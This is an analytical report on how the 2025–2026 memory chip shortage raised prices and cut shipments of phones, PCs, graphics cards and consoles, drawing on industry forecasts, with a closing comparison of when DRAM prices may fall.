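Costs rose 70% for cheap phones and 50% for flagships, which only partly explains why cheap phones are vanishing while flagships still sell. Cheap phones also have thin margins and poorer buyers, which explains much of the rest. Someone with $120 to spend can't buy a phone that now costs $178. Many flagship buyers in rich countries pay in interest-free installments, so an extra $100 adds only a few dollars a month.

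### Forecasts and actual shipments

On December 2, 2025, IDC expected smartphone shipments to fall by just 0.9% in 2026, only partly because of memory. Apple planned to move its next basic iPhone from autumn 2026 to early 2027, which would cut iPhone shipments by 4.2%, according to Popal, Reith and Scarsella's *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Grow 1.5% in 2025* (2025). Apple had about a fifth of the market, so the delay accounted for about 0.8 percentage points of the expected decline. IDC therefore expected shipments of all other phones to be almost flat.

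Less than three months later, Popal and Jeronimo (2026), in *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13% in 2026*, predicted the largest drop ever. IDC lowered its forecast twice more, in *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13.9% in 2026 as Memory Crisis* (2026) and *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (2026).

| Date of IDC forecast | Shipments in 2026 | Average price in 2026 | Shipments in 2027 |
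|---|---|---|---|
| December 2, 2025 | Down 0.9% | $465 | Not given |
| February 26, 2026 | Down 12.9% | $523 | Up about 2% |
| May 26, 2026 | Down 13.9% | $550 | Down 1.1% |
| August 26, 2026 | Down 16.7% | $581 | Down about 3% |
| December 2, 2026 | Down 14.0% | $586 | Down 12.6% |

The August figure for 2027 is estimated from Gangwar's report that IDC has since cut its forecast for that year by 72 million phones, to 953 million. That would make 2027 the first year below a billion since 2012.

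Smartphone shipments declined only modestly until the summer. They fell by 4.1% in the first quarter, to 289.7 million, according to Popal, Scarsella and colleagues' *Samsung and Apple Grew in Q1 2026 as Global Smartphone Shipments Decline* (2026), and by 7.4% in the second, to 276.3 million. In the third quarter they fell by 22%, to 255.3 million, the steepest quarterly decline on record, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026).

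IDC's latest forecast for 2026 smartphone shipments is higher than its August one. 凤凰网's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026) puts the latest forecast at 1.09 billion phones, which implies fourth-quarter shipments of about 269 million, 21% fewer than a year earlier. The August forecast implied only about 235 million for the quarter.

The reason may be early production rather than better sales. IDC counts a phone when it enters distribution, even if it then sits in a warehouse. In October it noted that some makers had raised production plans because they expected components to be scarcer in 2027, and warned that unsold phones could pile up. Nearly half of the 72 million phones that IDC cut from its 2027 forecast may therefore have moved into its 2026 forecast.

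Counterpoint also expects global smartphone shipments to fall by about 14% in 2026, but by only 6% in 2027, according to IANS's *Global smartphone shipments projected to fall 14 pc in 2026* (2026).

### Phones under $100

Makers shipped 171 million phones priced below $100 in 2025. Popal and Jeronimo called this part of the market "permanently uneconomical" because they did not expect memory to return to its old price even after the shortage eased. In the second quarter of 2026, shipments of these phones fell by almost 60%.

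A rough calculation supports IDC's view for the next few years. At the third quarter's average DRAM price of $1.90 per gigabit, 4 gigabytes would cost about $61. That average includes HBM and server memory, so a phone maker may pay less, but even at half that cost, DRAM alone would take up nearly a third of the price of a $100 phone.

The loss of cheap phones may not be permanent. Memory prices collapsed after the pandemic shortage and could do so again. In early December, TrendForce said older phone memory and NAND flash could start getting cheaper earlier than expected in 2027, partly because phone makers were cutting production, according to GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026). GeekRadar noted that cheap phones would return only if a manufacturer also committed to producing them and found retailers to stock them.

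IDC now expects makers to ship about 180 million phones below $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. That drop of 353 million is larger than the 314 million drop expected for the whole market, so shipments of phones above $200 would grow by about 39 million. Some of that growth will come from selling much the same phones at higher prices. For example, a model that cost $180 in 2025 and $230 in 2027 would move into the higher price group.

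The loss of cheap phones also raises the average price, which IDC expects to reach $682 in 2027, up from about $455 in 2025. If phones below $200 sold for an average of $130 in 2025, the others must have averaged about $690. At those same prices, the smaller share of cheap phones in 2027 would raise the overall average to about $585, accounting for more than half of the expected increase.

### How makers responded

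Phone makers raised prices first where they had the least margin to absorb higher costs. By April, phone prices had risen by as much as 40–50% in several emerging markets, according to Popal and colleagues. In March, Counterpoint had expected increases of about $30 on cheap phones and $150–200 on some flagships. IDC now expects every major brand to raise prices by 10–30%, Gangwar reported.

Makers could also keep the price and put less memory in the phone. IDC's *Higher ASPs, lower unit volumes* (2026) gives the example of a phone that would have had 12 gigabytes of DRAM and 256 gigabytes of storage a year earlier, and might now have 8 and 128 at the same price. This reversed a long trend toward more memory. The average phone had gained a gigabyte of DRAM during 2025. Makers also sold older models in new packaging, went back to 4G versions and used weaker processors and cameras in mid-range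 phones.

If memory is 58% of a phone's parts cost, halving the memory would cut that cost by about 29%, but a phone with too little memory runs modern apps badly. Many makers dropped their least profitable models instead. IANS reported that several contract manufacturers then cut capacity because the big Android brands had reduced their orders.

### Which makers lost the most

The figures below are changes from a year earlier. Those for the first two quarters are from IDC, and those for the third are from Omdia, as published in Semiconductor Today's *Smartphone shipments fall 20% year-on-year in Q3*.

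| Maker | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Up 3.6% | Up 8.1% | Down 5% |
| Apple | Up 3.3% | Up 14.9% | Flat |
| Xiaomi | Down 19.1% | Down 26.4% | Down 29% |
| OPPO | Down 9.9% | Down 17.1% | Down 39% |
| All makers | Down 4.1% | Down 7.4% | Down 20% |

Apple secured its memory early and sells mostly to people who can pay in installments. Purchases made before an expected price increase also helped its second-quarter sales, but they won't be repeated. Counterpoint expects Apple's shipments to fall by 1% in 2026 and 4% in 2027, according to 凤凰网's *Counterpoint：预计2027年全球智能手机出货再降6%* (2026).

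Part of Xiaomi's decline was deliberate. It shipped fewer of its older models in the first quarter to avoid raising their prices steeply, then cut its cheapest phones to protect its profits. Moving to more expensive phones is difficult for a company like Xiaomi because when the price of a $300 phone rises to $400, some buyers pay a little more for a Samsung or an iPhone instead.

Transsion, a Chinese company that sells cheap phones in Africa and other emerging markets, shipped fewer phones in the first quarter, with double-digit declines in Asia Pacific and in Central and Eastern Europe (TechInsights, 2026). Like Xiaomi, it was giving up sales volume to protect its margins, but it has even less other business to make up for the lost sales because cheap phones are its core business.

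Huawei was the main exception among Chinese makers. Its shipments rose 19.9% in the second quarter because it held its prices steady in China while its Android competitors raised theirs.

### Samsung as buyer and seller

Samsung makes both phones and the memory inside them. Its device division, which also sells televisions and home appliances, earned about 3 trillion won in the first quarter of 2026 and lost money in the second. Fortune (2026) reported that nearly all of the company's record second-quarter operating profit of 89.5 trillion won came from chips.

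The unit that makes phones and network equipment lost 700 billion won in the second quarter, its first quarterly loss ever, according to Money Today (2026). A year earlier it had made a profit of 3.1 trillion won. Revenue rose 13.7% to 33.2 trillion won, but costs rose about 30%, from 26.1 trillion to 33.9 trillion won.

Samsung shipped 8.1% more phones that quarter. If phones account for most of the unit's business, it took in about 5% more per phone and spent about 20% more on each. Financial News' *Samsung Memory Soars, but Galaxy Struggles* (2026) described the company as in a vicious cycle, where raising prices to cover more of the cost also drives away customers.

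Samsung could sell memory to its phone unit below the market price, but that would only move profit from one part of the company to another. Suppose a chip costs $10 to make and a cloud provider would pay $60 for it. If the phone unit gets the chip for $10, its results look much better, but Samsung as a whole earns $50 less than it could have. The phone unit's loss suggests that it pays close to the market price.

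Samsung's memory business still helps its phone unit get enough chips. Counterpoint cited Samsung's own components as one reason the company should do better than the smartphone market in both 2026 and 2027. In the third quarter, however, the phone unit was still losing money and its shipments had begun to fall.

### Where buyers lose most

African buyers are the most exposed. Nearly 60% of the smartphones shipped in Africa in 2025 cost less than $150, compared with about 30% in India and 28% worldwide. In May, IDC expected shipments to the Middle East and Africa to fall by 23% in 2026, and it now expects a further 20.1% fall in 2027. Shipments to the region in 2027 would then be about 38% lower than in 2025.

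IDC expected people who could no longer afford a new smartphone to keep their old one or buy a used one. It warned that as smartphones below $50 disappeared, some people might go back to feature phones, which make calls and run only simple programs. Buyers in rich countries were much less affected. IDC expected smartphone sales in Western Europe to fall by only 4.5% in 2027.

China is in between. IDC forecast declines there of 13% in 2026 and 16.2% in 2027, and phone sales during November's Singles' Day shopping festival fell 22% from a year earlier. But Chinese buyers can turn to Huawei's cheaper models, which are much harder to find elsewhere.

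### Other causes of weak sales

Before IDC took the memory shortage into account, it expected smartphone shipments to grow by 1.2% in 2026. It now expects a 14% decline, a difference of about 15 percentage points. Apple's delayed iPhone accounts for perhaps one of those points.

The war between the United States and Iran raised oil and transport costs, and in May IDC named it as a second cause of the decline. But IDC had already cut its forecast to −12.9% in February, without mentioning the war, and it cut the forecast by only one more percentage point in May.

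US tariffs probably had a small effect on worldwide sales. The Supreme Court struck down most of them in February, and the government replaced them with a 10% tariff on imports that it planned to raise to 15%. If tariffs were a main cause, sales should have fallen more in North America than in other regions, but in May IDC forecast a decline of just 6.3% there. Buyers there are also richer and mostly choose expensive phones, which may partly explain the small decline, so tariffs could still have reduced sales somewhat.

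Longer replacement cycles matter more, but they are partly a result of expensive memory. If people who replaced their phones every four years start waiting four and a half, makers sell 11% fewer replacements a year. IDC's Francisco Jeronimo said in October that many buyers were keeping their phones longer as higher prices reached the shops. Some would have waited anyway, since phones were already lasting longer and improving slowly. Shipment figures can't show how many people waited because of the price.

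## Laptops, graphics cards and other devices

PC shipments held up longer than phone shipments in 2026, then fell almost as steeply. They were down 3.8% from a year earlier in the second quarter and 20.1% in the third, according to IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026). Graphics card prices barely changed between February and July, then rose 35% in about three months.

### Forecasts for PCs

In November 2025, IDC expected PC shipments to fall 2.4% in 2026. On March 12, it changed its forecast to an 11.3% drop because of memory shortages, rising component prices and other supply problems, according to Ubrani and Reith's *IDC Cuts 2026 PC Outlook to -11.3%* (2026). Its latest forecast is a 13.9% drop, to 255 million PCs, according to 199IT's *IDC：2026年全球PC出货量2.55亿台，同比下降13.9%* (2026).

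IDC expects PC shipments to fall another 11.2% in 2027 and expects no relief from the memory shortage until late 2028, according to *Think PC prices are bad now?* (Hunt, 2026). That decline would leave 2027 shipments at about 226 million, almost 24% below the 2025 level. IDC expects only a slight rebound in 2028, according to TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026).

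In March, IDC expected buyers to spend $274 billion on PCs in 2026, 1.6% more than in 2025, while buying 11.3% fewer machines. The average price would therefore rise by about 15% (1.016 ÷ 0.887 = 1.145). IDC's phone forecast from two weeks earlier implied almost the same increase. IDC has since nearly doubled its estimate of the increase in phone prices, so the increase for PCs is probably larger now too.

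Some of the decline would have happened without the memory shortage, because many companies had already bought new PCs to run Windows 11 around October 2025, when Microsoft ended normal support for Windows 10. But IDC knew about these upgrades when it forecast a fall of 2.4%, so they can't explain why its forecast is now more than 11 percentage points lower.

### Laptops under $500

HP told investors in February 2026 that memory made up about 35% of the cost of materials in its PCs, up from 15–18% a quarter earlier. If the prices of other parts stayed the same, memory became 2.5 to 3 times as expensive and raised the total cost of materials by 26–31%. Contract prices for conventional DRAM rose by a similar amount, nearly tripling over the last quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026.

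Gartner expected higher memory prices to make laptops under $500 unprofitable within two years. If the materials in a $500 laptop cost $400 before the shortage and rose by the same 26–31% as in HP's figures, they would now cost $505–523. The maker would lose money before paying for assembly, shipping or the shop's margin.

Ubrani and Reith expected some makers to lower specifications to keep prices down. At the third quarter's average DRAM price, cutting a laptop's memory from 16 gigabytes to 8 saves about $120. A laptop with 8 gigabytes can handle email and documents, but it slows down with many browser tabs open. It also doesn't qualify as a Copilot+ PC, Microsoft's label for laptops that run AI features on the machine, which requires 16 gigabytes.

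In March, IDC also expected tablet shipments to fall by 7.6% in 2026 while spending on tablets rose by 3.9%, which implies an average price about 12% higher. Ubrani said that "the era of bargain-priced PCs and tablets is behind us for now" and did not expect prices to return to their 2025 level even after memory gets cheaper.

### How early buying hid the decline

IDC counts PCs, like phones, when they enter distribution, so shipments can stay high while fewer people buy computers. Suppose makers shipped 100 PCs a quarter in 2025, and users buy 10% fewer, or 90 a quarter, throughout 2026. If shops order 10 extra in each of the first two quarters to get ahead of price increases, shipments stay at 100 until the end of June. The shops then have 20 unsold PCs, so they order only 80 in each of the next two quarters, and shipments fall 20% from a year earlier, twice the drop in purchases.

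Something similar happened in 2026. The third quarter is normally busier than the second, but PC shipments fell by 9.1% between the two, to 62.7 million. IDC found that distributors and shops were still selling the PCs they had stocked up on earlier. Shipments had been 78.5 million a year earlier, according to Silva (2026), in *IDC report shows worldwide PC shipments dropped 20.1% in Q3 2026*. Slashdot's *Q3 2026 Was Historically Bad For PC Shipments* (2026) quotes PCMag's report that this was the worst third-quarter decline IDC had ever recorded and that Lenovo, Dell and HP each shipped over 20% fewer PCs.

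Shipments in the second and third quarters combined were about 12% lower than a year earlier. This figure is a better guide to underlying demand than either quarter alone, though it may still understate demand because shops had also bought early in the first quarter.

PC makers also stockpiled parts. Lenovo's chief financial officer said in late 2025 that the company held about 50% more memory than usual. Stockpiles like this let large makers keep building PCs with memory bought at the old prices for a few more months, while smaller rivals paid the new ones.

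Counterpoint found that PC shipments fell 21% in the third quarter of 2026 and expected them to fall 27% in the fourth (Kang, 2026, *Global PC Shipments Plunge 21% in Q3 2026*). IDC's forecast of 255 million PCs for the year implies a similar fourth-quarter drop. Subtracting the second and third quarters leaves about 123 million PCs for the first and fourth, 23 million fewer than in the same quarters of 2025. Shipments did not fall in the first quarter, so the whole drop has to come in the fourth. If makers shipped 80–85 million PCs in the last quarter of 2025, that is a fall of 27–28%.

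Processor supply also limited some PC makers in the spring. By October, shops worried mainly about having too many expensive PCs. IDC thought this could lead to some promotions, but not to prices anywhere near those of a year earlier.

### Why graphics cards compete with AI chips

A graphics card has its own DRAM, called GDDR, soldered around the GPU. A chip of GDDR7, the newest generation, has 32 data lines, at least twice as many as an ordinary DRAM chip, and runs each several times faster. GDDR is slower than HBM but much cheaper, because it needs no stacking or interposer. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make it in the same fabs as their other DRAM, so wafers used for HBM or server memory aren't available for GDDR.

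The GPU itself also competes with AI chips for wafers. TSMC makes the processors for NVIDIA's current gaming cards, the RTX 50 series, on a version of its 4nm process, which it also uses for NVIDIA's generation of AI chips before Rubin. NVIDIA can also sell the processor from its fastest gaming card, the RTX 5090, on a workstation card with 96 gigabytes of memory that costs several times the gaming card's list price of $1,999. Gaming cards are among the least profitable products NVIDIA can make with scarce wafers and memory.

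The memory shortage may also be delaying new models. According to *Nvidia RTX 50 Super GPUs are reportedly ready, but stuck in limbo* (Morales, 2026), NVIDIA had reportedly finished its RTX 50 Super cards by July but not released them, because they need 3-gigabyte GDDR7 chips that cost two to three times as much as the 2-gigabyte ones. A card with eight of the larger chips would have 24 gigabytes of memory instead of 16, an increase of 50%.

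### Graphics card prices from April to November

In April, graphics cards in the United States cost about 22% more than their list prices, according to Wccftech's *Australia Buyers Pay Just 9.5% More For GPUs* (2026). Prices had risen by 20–30% in most countries over the winter but had hardly moved since February. TechSpot (2026) still found little change in the price of NVIDIA's cheapest card, the RTX 5050, in early July.

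Contract prices for conventional DRAM rose by more than half in the same spring. Card makers were probably still using memory they had bought earlier, and shops were selling cards built months before.

The calm ended in late July, when NVIDIA raised its graphics card prices for the third time that year, by up to 30%. *NVIDIA Hikes Graphics Card Prices For The Third Time This Year* (Saleem, 2026) reported that the increase covered many more models than the one in May, and that rumors about it had emptied shop shelves.

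The US prices below come from TechSpot's *Graphics Card Prices Are Rising Fast (Again)* (2026). Each is the lowest price of any card in stock, so most buyers paid more.

| Card | Memory | List price | February | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA RTX 5060 | 8 GB | $299 | $300 | $340 | $450 |
| NVIDIA RTX 5060 Ti | 16 GB | $429 | $500 | $570 | $730 |
| NVIDIA RTX 5070 | 12 GB | $549 | $550 | $600 | $800 |
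| NVIDIA RTX 5080 | 16 GB | $999 | $1,400 | $1,250 | $1,550 |
| NVIDIA RTX 5090 | 32 GB | $1,999 | $3,500 | $3,980 | $4,900 |
| AMD Radeon RX 9070 | 16 GB | $549 | $570 | $620 | $630 |

GPU prices across 10 countries rose by 15% between July and August and by another 7% in September. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) put the total increase at 35% by the end of October, which implies a rise of about 10% that month. The RTX 5050, which had cost $290 in July, by then started at $420 in the United States.

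Other trackers show a less even rise. Club386's *Average Nvidia GeForce RTX 50 GPU prices rise by up to 39%* (2026) compares median prices in June and August, and finds an increase of 39% for the 16-gigabyte RTX 5060 Ti but 3% for the RTX 5080. TechSpot's lowest price for the RTX 5080 rose by 24% in one month. The two RTX 5080 figures can both be correct, because the lowest price jumps when the cheapest cards sell out, while the median hardly changes.

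The RTX 5090 became hard to find. Its median price was $4,299 in June, and by the start of September the lowest price was $5,199. By September 14, large American online shops had sold out of their own stock, and third-party sellers on their sites were asking $6,500 to $9,500, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US*. Gamers who wanted a fast NVIDIA card were left with the RTX 5080, which reached $2,000 by late October, as Stockton (2026) reported in *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000*.

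In November, Chinese suppliers expected another round of price increases. Leong (2026), in *GeForce RTX 50 GPUs Tipped For Big Price Hikes This Month*, put the increases at $370–420 for the RTX 5080 and about $500 for some versions of the RTX 5090. These figures came from distributors and card makers, and NVIDIA had not announced them. Hively (2026), in *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*, blamed the problem on tight DRAM supply and saw little prospect of improvement.

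### How much of the increase is memory

TechSpot had estimated that if the price of GDDR7 tripled, NVIDIA cards with 16 gigabytes would cost at least $250 more and those with 12 gigabytes about $200 more. By August, the 16-gigabyte RTX 5060 Ti and RTX 5070 Ti were about $300 above their list prices, and the 12-gigabyte RTX 5070 was $250 above. Higher memory prices could therefore explain most of the increase for these cards.

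The cost of memory accounts for only part of the price increases on the most expensive cards. The RTX 5080 also has 16 gigabytes but was $550 above its list price. By the same estimate, the 32 gigabytes in an RTX 5090 would add about $500, or less than a fifth of its $2,900 increase. The rest must come from scarcity and from buyers who will pay more than gamers do. TechSpot attributes the RTX 5090's price largely to its speed at AI work and its 32 gigabytes of memory, which allow it to run fairly large AI models at home or in a small office.

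Prices for AMD's Radeon cards rose less than NVIDIA's. In August, the RX 9070 sold for only about $80 above its list price, although it also has 16 gigabytes of memory. AMD uses the older GDDR6 memory and has different margins from NVIDIA. TechSpot expected Radeon prices to catch up later in the year, and AMD raised its prices before NVIDIA's reported November increase. Intel's Arc B570 was among the cheapest cards at $260, but in several countries TechSpot found only one or two on sale.

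### Consoles and hobby computers

Game consoles use the same memory as some graphics cards, and their makers have less profit to absorb higher costs. Sony's PlayStation 5, which has 16 gigabytes of GDDR6, cost about $500 in the United States in mid-2025 and $150 more by August 2026. TechSpot attributes a good part of the increase to GDDR6 and flash storage, but Sony added $50 of that in August 2025, before memory prices rose most steeply, so memory can account for $100 at most. Sony also cut the price by $100 for Black Friday in November 2025. It can afford such discounts because it also earns money from every game it sells.

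Valve, which runs the largest online shop for PC games, had planned to release its Steam Machine, a small gaming computer for the living room, in early 2026, but delayed it because of memory prices. Since the Steam Machine was not yet on sale, Valve could wait more easily than Sony, which would have had to raise the price of an existing console or stop selling it. Waiting is still risky when memory keeps getting more expensive.

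The British company Raspberry Pi makes single-board computers that hobbyists, schools and small manufacturers build into their own projects. In December 2025 it raised the price of its 16-gigabyte Raspberry Pi 5 from $120 to $145 and introduced a 1-gigabyte version for $45, which lets buyers with simple jobs, such as reading sensors, avoid paying for memory they don't need. By the third quarter of 2026, 16 gigabytes of DRAM would have cost about $243 at DRAM makers' average price, far more than the whole computer had cost in December.

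### Retail memory and the end of Crucial

People who build or upgrade their own PCs usually buy DDR5 as a kit of two modules totaling 32 gigabytes. At the makers' average DRAM price in the third quarter of 2026, the chips in such a kit would cost $486, compared with $51–77 at the earlier prices that Counterpoint's MS Hwang recalled. Kits for home users may contain cheaper chips than the average, but module makers and shops add their own costs and profit.

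In late 2025, shops in Akihabara, Tokyo's electronics district, limited how much memory each customer could buy, and some popular DDR5 modules more than doubled in price. Memory kit prices dipped in March 2026, probably because demand was weak. A shop can discount modules it bought months ago if customers stop buying, but it has to pay the current price when it restocks.

Shoppers also lost Crucial, one of the few brands owned by a memory maker. Micron said in December 2025 that it was closing the brand to improve supply for larger customers in faster-growing markets. It shipped Crucial products until February 2026 and promised to honor their warranties. Most other brands, such as Corsair, buy their chips from the same few makers, which already gave them low priority.

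Micron kept its production capacity when it closed Crucial, and it could sell the same chips to data centers and PC makers. Consumer devices were also still profitable for Micron, as the high margin of its phone and PC unit shows. But retail customers don't sign five-year contracts, and a retail brand needs packaging, advertising and customer support.

Chinese memory did not fill the gap for PC makers in 2026. China's ChangXin and the smaller Taiwanese makers together have only about 10% of the DRAM market. To cover even the 6.3% shortfall that Gartner estimated, they would have had to raise output by about two-thirds in a year. Chinese makers also had trouble getting equipment, because Samsung and SK Hynix stopped selling them used chipmaking machines in 2025 for fear of trouble with the US government. IDC kept lowering its PC forecasts, which it would have had little reason to do if Chinese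 chips had replaced much of the missing supply.

### Who can wait

Someone whose computer still works loses little by keeping it, though by IDC's forecast memory could take two years or more to get cheaper. Anyone who expects to need a PC sooner may do better to look for a promotion while shops have too much stock.

Buying used parts saves less than it once did because their prices tend to follow those of new parts. Prices of used graphics cards on eBay rose by 5.7% in the six weeks to late September, and those of the RTX 5080 and AMD's older RX 7900 XTX rose by 27% (Murtaza, 2026, *Used graphics card prices rise 5.7% on eBay*). A complete used PC can be a better deal than separate parts if the seller has not accounted for the higher price of memory.

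Accepting less memory is easiest for people with light or flexible needs. In August, a gamer could save $230 by choosing the RTX 5060 Ti with 8 gigabytes instead of 16, but would have to accept lower image quality in some newer games. Desktop owners can also start with a small amount of memory and add more later, but buyers of many thin laptops can't because the memory is soldered in place.

Video editors, engineers and people who run AI models on their own computers can't always use less memory, because their files or models may not fit. Companies also need laptops for new employees, and schools have to replace the ones their pupils break. Companies that still use Windows 10 can put off replacing their PCs by paying Microsoft for security updates, but only until October 2028, about when IDC expects the memory shortage to begin easing.

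## Forecasts of when the memory shortage will end

IDC's date of late 2028 is near the middle of the forecasts. SK Hynix expects demand for memory to exceed supply through 2030, while TrendForce expects contract prices for conventional DRAM to level off in the second half of 2027 and start falling in the first quarter of 2028. These two forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because SK Hynix is forecasting quantities and TrendForce prices.

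### Three ways a shortage can end

The end of a shortage can mean the point when prices stop rising, when they start to fall, or when makers can meet all demand at normal prices. These points can be years apart.

Suppose customers would buy 100 units of memory at an ordinary price, but makers can supply only 80. The price rises until customers want only 80. If makers later supply 90, the price falls until customers buy the extra 10, but at the ordinary price they would still want 10 more than makers can supply. A phone maker would call this the end of the crisis, while a memory maker could truthfully say that demand still exceeded supply.

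DRAM prices would remain high even after they stopped rising. GF Securities, a Chinese brokerage, expects contract prices to rise 6% in the first quarter of 2027, 3% in the second and not at all after that, according to 金融界's *广发证券下修明年DRAM涨价幅度预测，但仍看多三大原厂* (2026). Combined with TrendForce's figures for 2026, that path would make conventional DRAM about 38% more expensive on average in 2027 than in 2026, because buyers paid much less in the first months of 2026. This is consistent with TrendForce's forecast that DRAM revenue will grow 69% in 2027, to $1.15 trillion, reported in 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026). Prices 38% higher, with 22% more bits, would increase revenue by 68%.

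### The case for a long shortage

SK Group's chairman said in March that wafer supply would stay more than 20% behind demand through 2030. SK Hynix also forecast a shortage until 2030 when it reported its results on October 28. According to IT之家's *SK海力士：预计存储市场供不应求局面将持续至2030年* (2026), the company argued that AI was raising productivity and revenue for the companies that use it, which pays for more data centers, and that ordinary businesses and governments were now investing alongside a few technology giants. It expects self-driving cars and robots to add to demand later in the decade. On the supply side, it said that each new manufacturing process was harder to introduce and that fabs took a long time to build.

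SK Hynix said on its earnings call that customers wanted more than twice what it could supply and that its DRAM and HBM were "effectively sold out" through 2029, as reported by 董 (2026) in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*. The sold-out supply includes volumes still under negotiation; signed agreements cover just over half of the company's capacity in 2027 and 2028. Padded orders may explain part of the excess demand, and part of the gap Micron described when it said customers were getting about half of what they asked for.

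SK Hynix also argued that memory output would grow more slowly than the number of fabs, because HBM takes more production steps and moving to finer processes now adds fewer bits per wafer than it used to. Both points are sound, but these effects have not yet slowed growth much. The company expects the DRAM demand that the industry can meet to grow by around 25% in 2027, no slower than the growth Micron forecast for 2026.

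Like SK Hynix, Micron expects supply to be tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, according to *强劲的2027、审慎的2028* (张, 2026). It says customers want more memory over the next five years than it can promise them. Samsung has sold all the HBM it plans to make in 2027 and intends to more than double its shipments of the newest types that year. This will leave fewer wafers for other memory unless its total capacity grows fast enough.

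Some smaller companies sound even more pessimistic. Gerry Chen, chief executive of the Taiwanese module maker Team Group, said on November 2 that the worst would last until the end of June 2027. He saw "no downward price trend whatsoever" in 2027 and did not expect supply and demand to balance before the second half of 2028 (Herbst, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*, 2026). ADATA, another Taiwanese module maker, warned in July that the DRAM shortage could last ten more years (TechSpot, *NAND shortages could finally ease in 2027*, 2026), but no fab schedule supports a date that distant.

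All these companies gain if their customers believe their forecasts. A cloud provider that expects a shortage until 2030 is more likely to sign the five-year agreements that SK Hynix is negotiating, and to accept a minimum price. Shareholders also like such forecasts, and SK Hynix's shares rose almost 11% on the day of its results. Rising prices also increase the value of the chips that Team Group has in stock, and the company's gross margin rose from 42.8% to 49.3% in one quarter.

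Chen also knew first-hand that Team Group was not receiving all the memory in its contracts and had to pay 30–50% more for the rest on the spot market. This is good evidence of how hard it was for a small buyer to get memory in late 2026, but it is of little use for forecasting supply in 2028.

The big makers' spending is more convincing than their predictions. SK Hynix now plans to finish its four fabs at Yongin in 2033 instead of 2045, and it is investing about 54 trillion won in two new fabs, one at Yongin and one at Cheongju. It would be unlikely to do this if it expected a long glut. But Samsung and Micron are also expanding, and their combined construction is the main reason to think the shortage will end before 2030.

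### The case for an earlier turn

At the end of July, TrendForce still expected tight supply and firm prices for DRAM throughout 2027, according to 第一财经's *集邦咨询：2027年下半年NAND Flash供给将趋向宽松 价格可能面临修正压力* (2026). On November 18 it forecast that average DRAM prices would rise more slowly over the course of 2027, by 5–10% in the first quarter and 0–5% in each of the last two, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). It became more cautious again in releases on November 25 and 27, which すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026) details.

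The November 25 release reported that early in the fourth quarter some Chinese cloud providers began cutting the server DRAM they planned to buy for 2027 outside their long-term agreements. GF Securities blamed a shortage of GPUs, without which the memory is of little use, and estimated the cut at about 1% of world DRAM demand. North American cloud providers immediately took the memory instead, so the cut did little to ease the shortage, but it showed that some large buyers were no longer ordering everything they could get.

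Two days later, TrendForce said companies across the supply chain were reviewing their plans for 2027 and 2028, for several reasons:

- The results of the US midterm elections could slow data center construction.
- NVIDIA might change how it helps finance neoclouds, the specialist companies that rent out AI computing.
- New US rules limit the advanced chips available to data centers that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies.

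In TrendForce's central scenario, contract prices for every type of DRAM start falling in the first quarter of 2028. TrendForce assumes that memory makers' new capacity and denser processes will keep the supply of bits growing strongly through 2028, and that phone and PC makers will have little room to pay more. It also assumes that growth in server shipments will slow in 2028, as it currently forecasts.

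In the pessimistic scenario, the slowdown in servers comes earlier, in 2027. Server makers cut their orders further, companies throughout the supply chain use up their stocks, neoclouds merge or invest less, and the United States tightens its export rules again. Conventional DRAM prices would then start falling in the last quarter of 2027, only one quarter earlier than in the central scenario, but they would fall more steeply in 2028.

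The NAND flash shortage may already be easing. TrendForce expects contract prices to be flat or fall by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027, then to fall from the second quarter onward. Chinese cloud providers have cut their orders for solid-state drives, and extra American orders were too small to make up for it. PC and phone makers are also fitting less storage. TrendForce expects the supply of NAND bits to grow by 25–30% in 2027, according to GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026), while SK Hynix expects demand to grow by a high-teens percentage. If supply and demand were equal at the end of 2026 and demand then grew by 18%, supply would exceed demand by 6–10% a year later. In mid-November, TechSpot's *NAND flash prices fell 20% in the last two weeks* (2026) reported a sharp drop, probably in spot prices, which usually move before contract prices.

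Counterpoint's view seems to have changed during the year. In April, its growth rates implied that the makers' plans would leave DRAM short beyond the end of 2027. In November, it expected price increases to shrink through the first quarter of 2027 and prices to stabilize around the middle of that year. Both can be right, since the April figures were about capacity and the November forecast was about prices.

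### The forecasts side by side

Investment banks mostly expect prices to fall in 2028. Goldman Sachs thinks 2027 could be the tightest year for DRAM supply in 15 years, but expects the shortfall to narrow from 5.1% that year to 1.2% in 2028 (김, 2026, *반도체 호시절도 내년까지"…삼전닉스 목표가 잇따라 낮춘 IB들*). The Beijing consultancy Sigmaintell expects the supply gap to narrow significantly in 2027 and the memory market to grow through 2028, with a possible pullback in 2029 (Chiang, 2026, *Sigmaintell*).

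| Forecaster, date in 2026 | DRAM prices level off | DRAM prices fall | Supply meets demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmaintell, September | Not given | Not given | Gap much smaller in 2027 |
| SK Hynix, October | Not given | Not given | After 2030 |
| Team Group, November | Not given | Not in 2027 | Second half of 2028 at the earliest |
| Counterpoint, November | Around mid-2027 | Not given | Not given |
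| Goldman Sachs, November | Not given | 2028 | Nearly, in 2028 |
| GF Securities, November | Second half of 2027 | 2028 | After 2028 |
| TrendForce, November | Possibly second half of 2027 | First quarter of 2028 | Shortage eases in 2028 |

Of the forecasters in the table who give a date for falling DRAM prices, only TrendForce, in its pessimistic scenario, puts it before 2028. The forecasters disagree mainly about when supply will meet demand.

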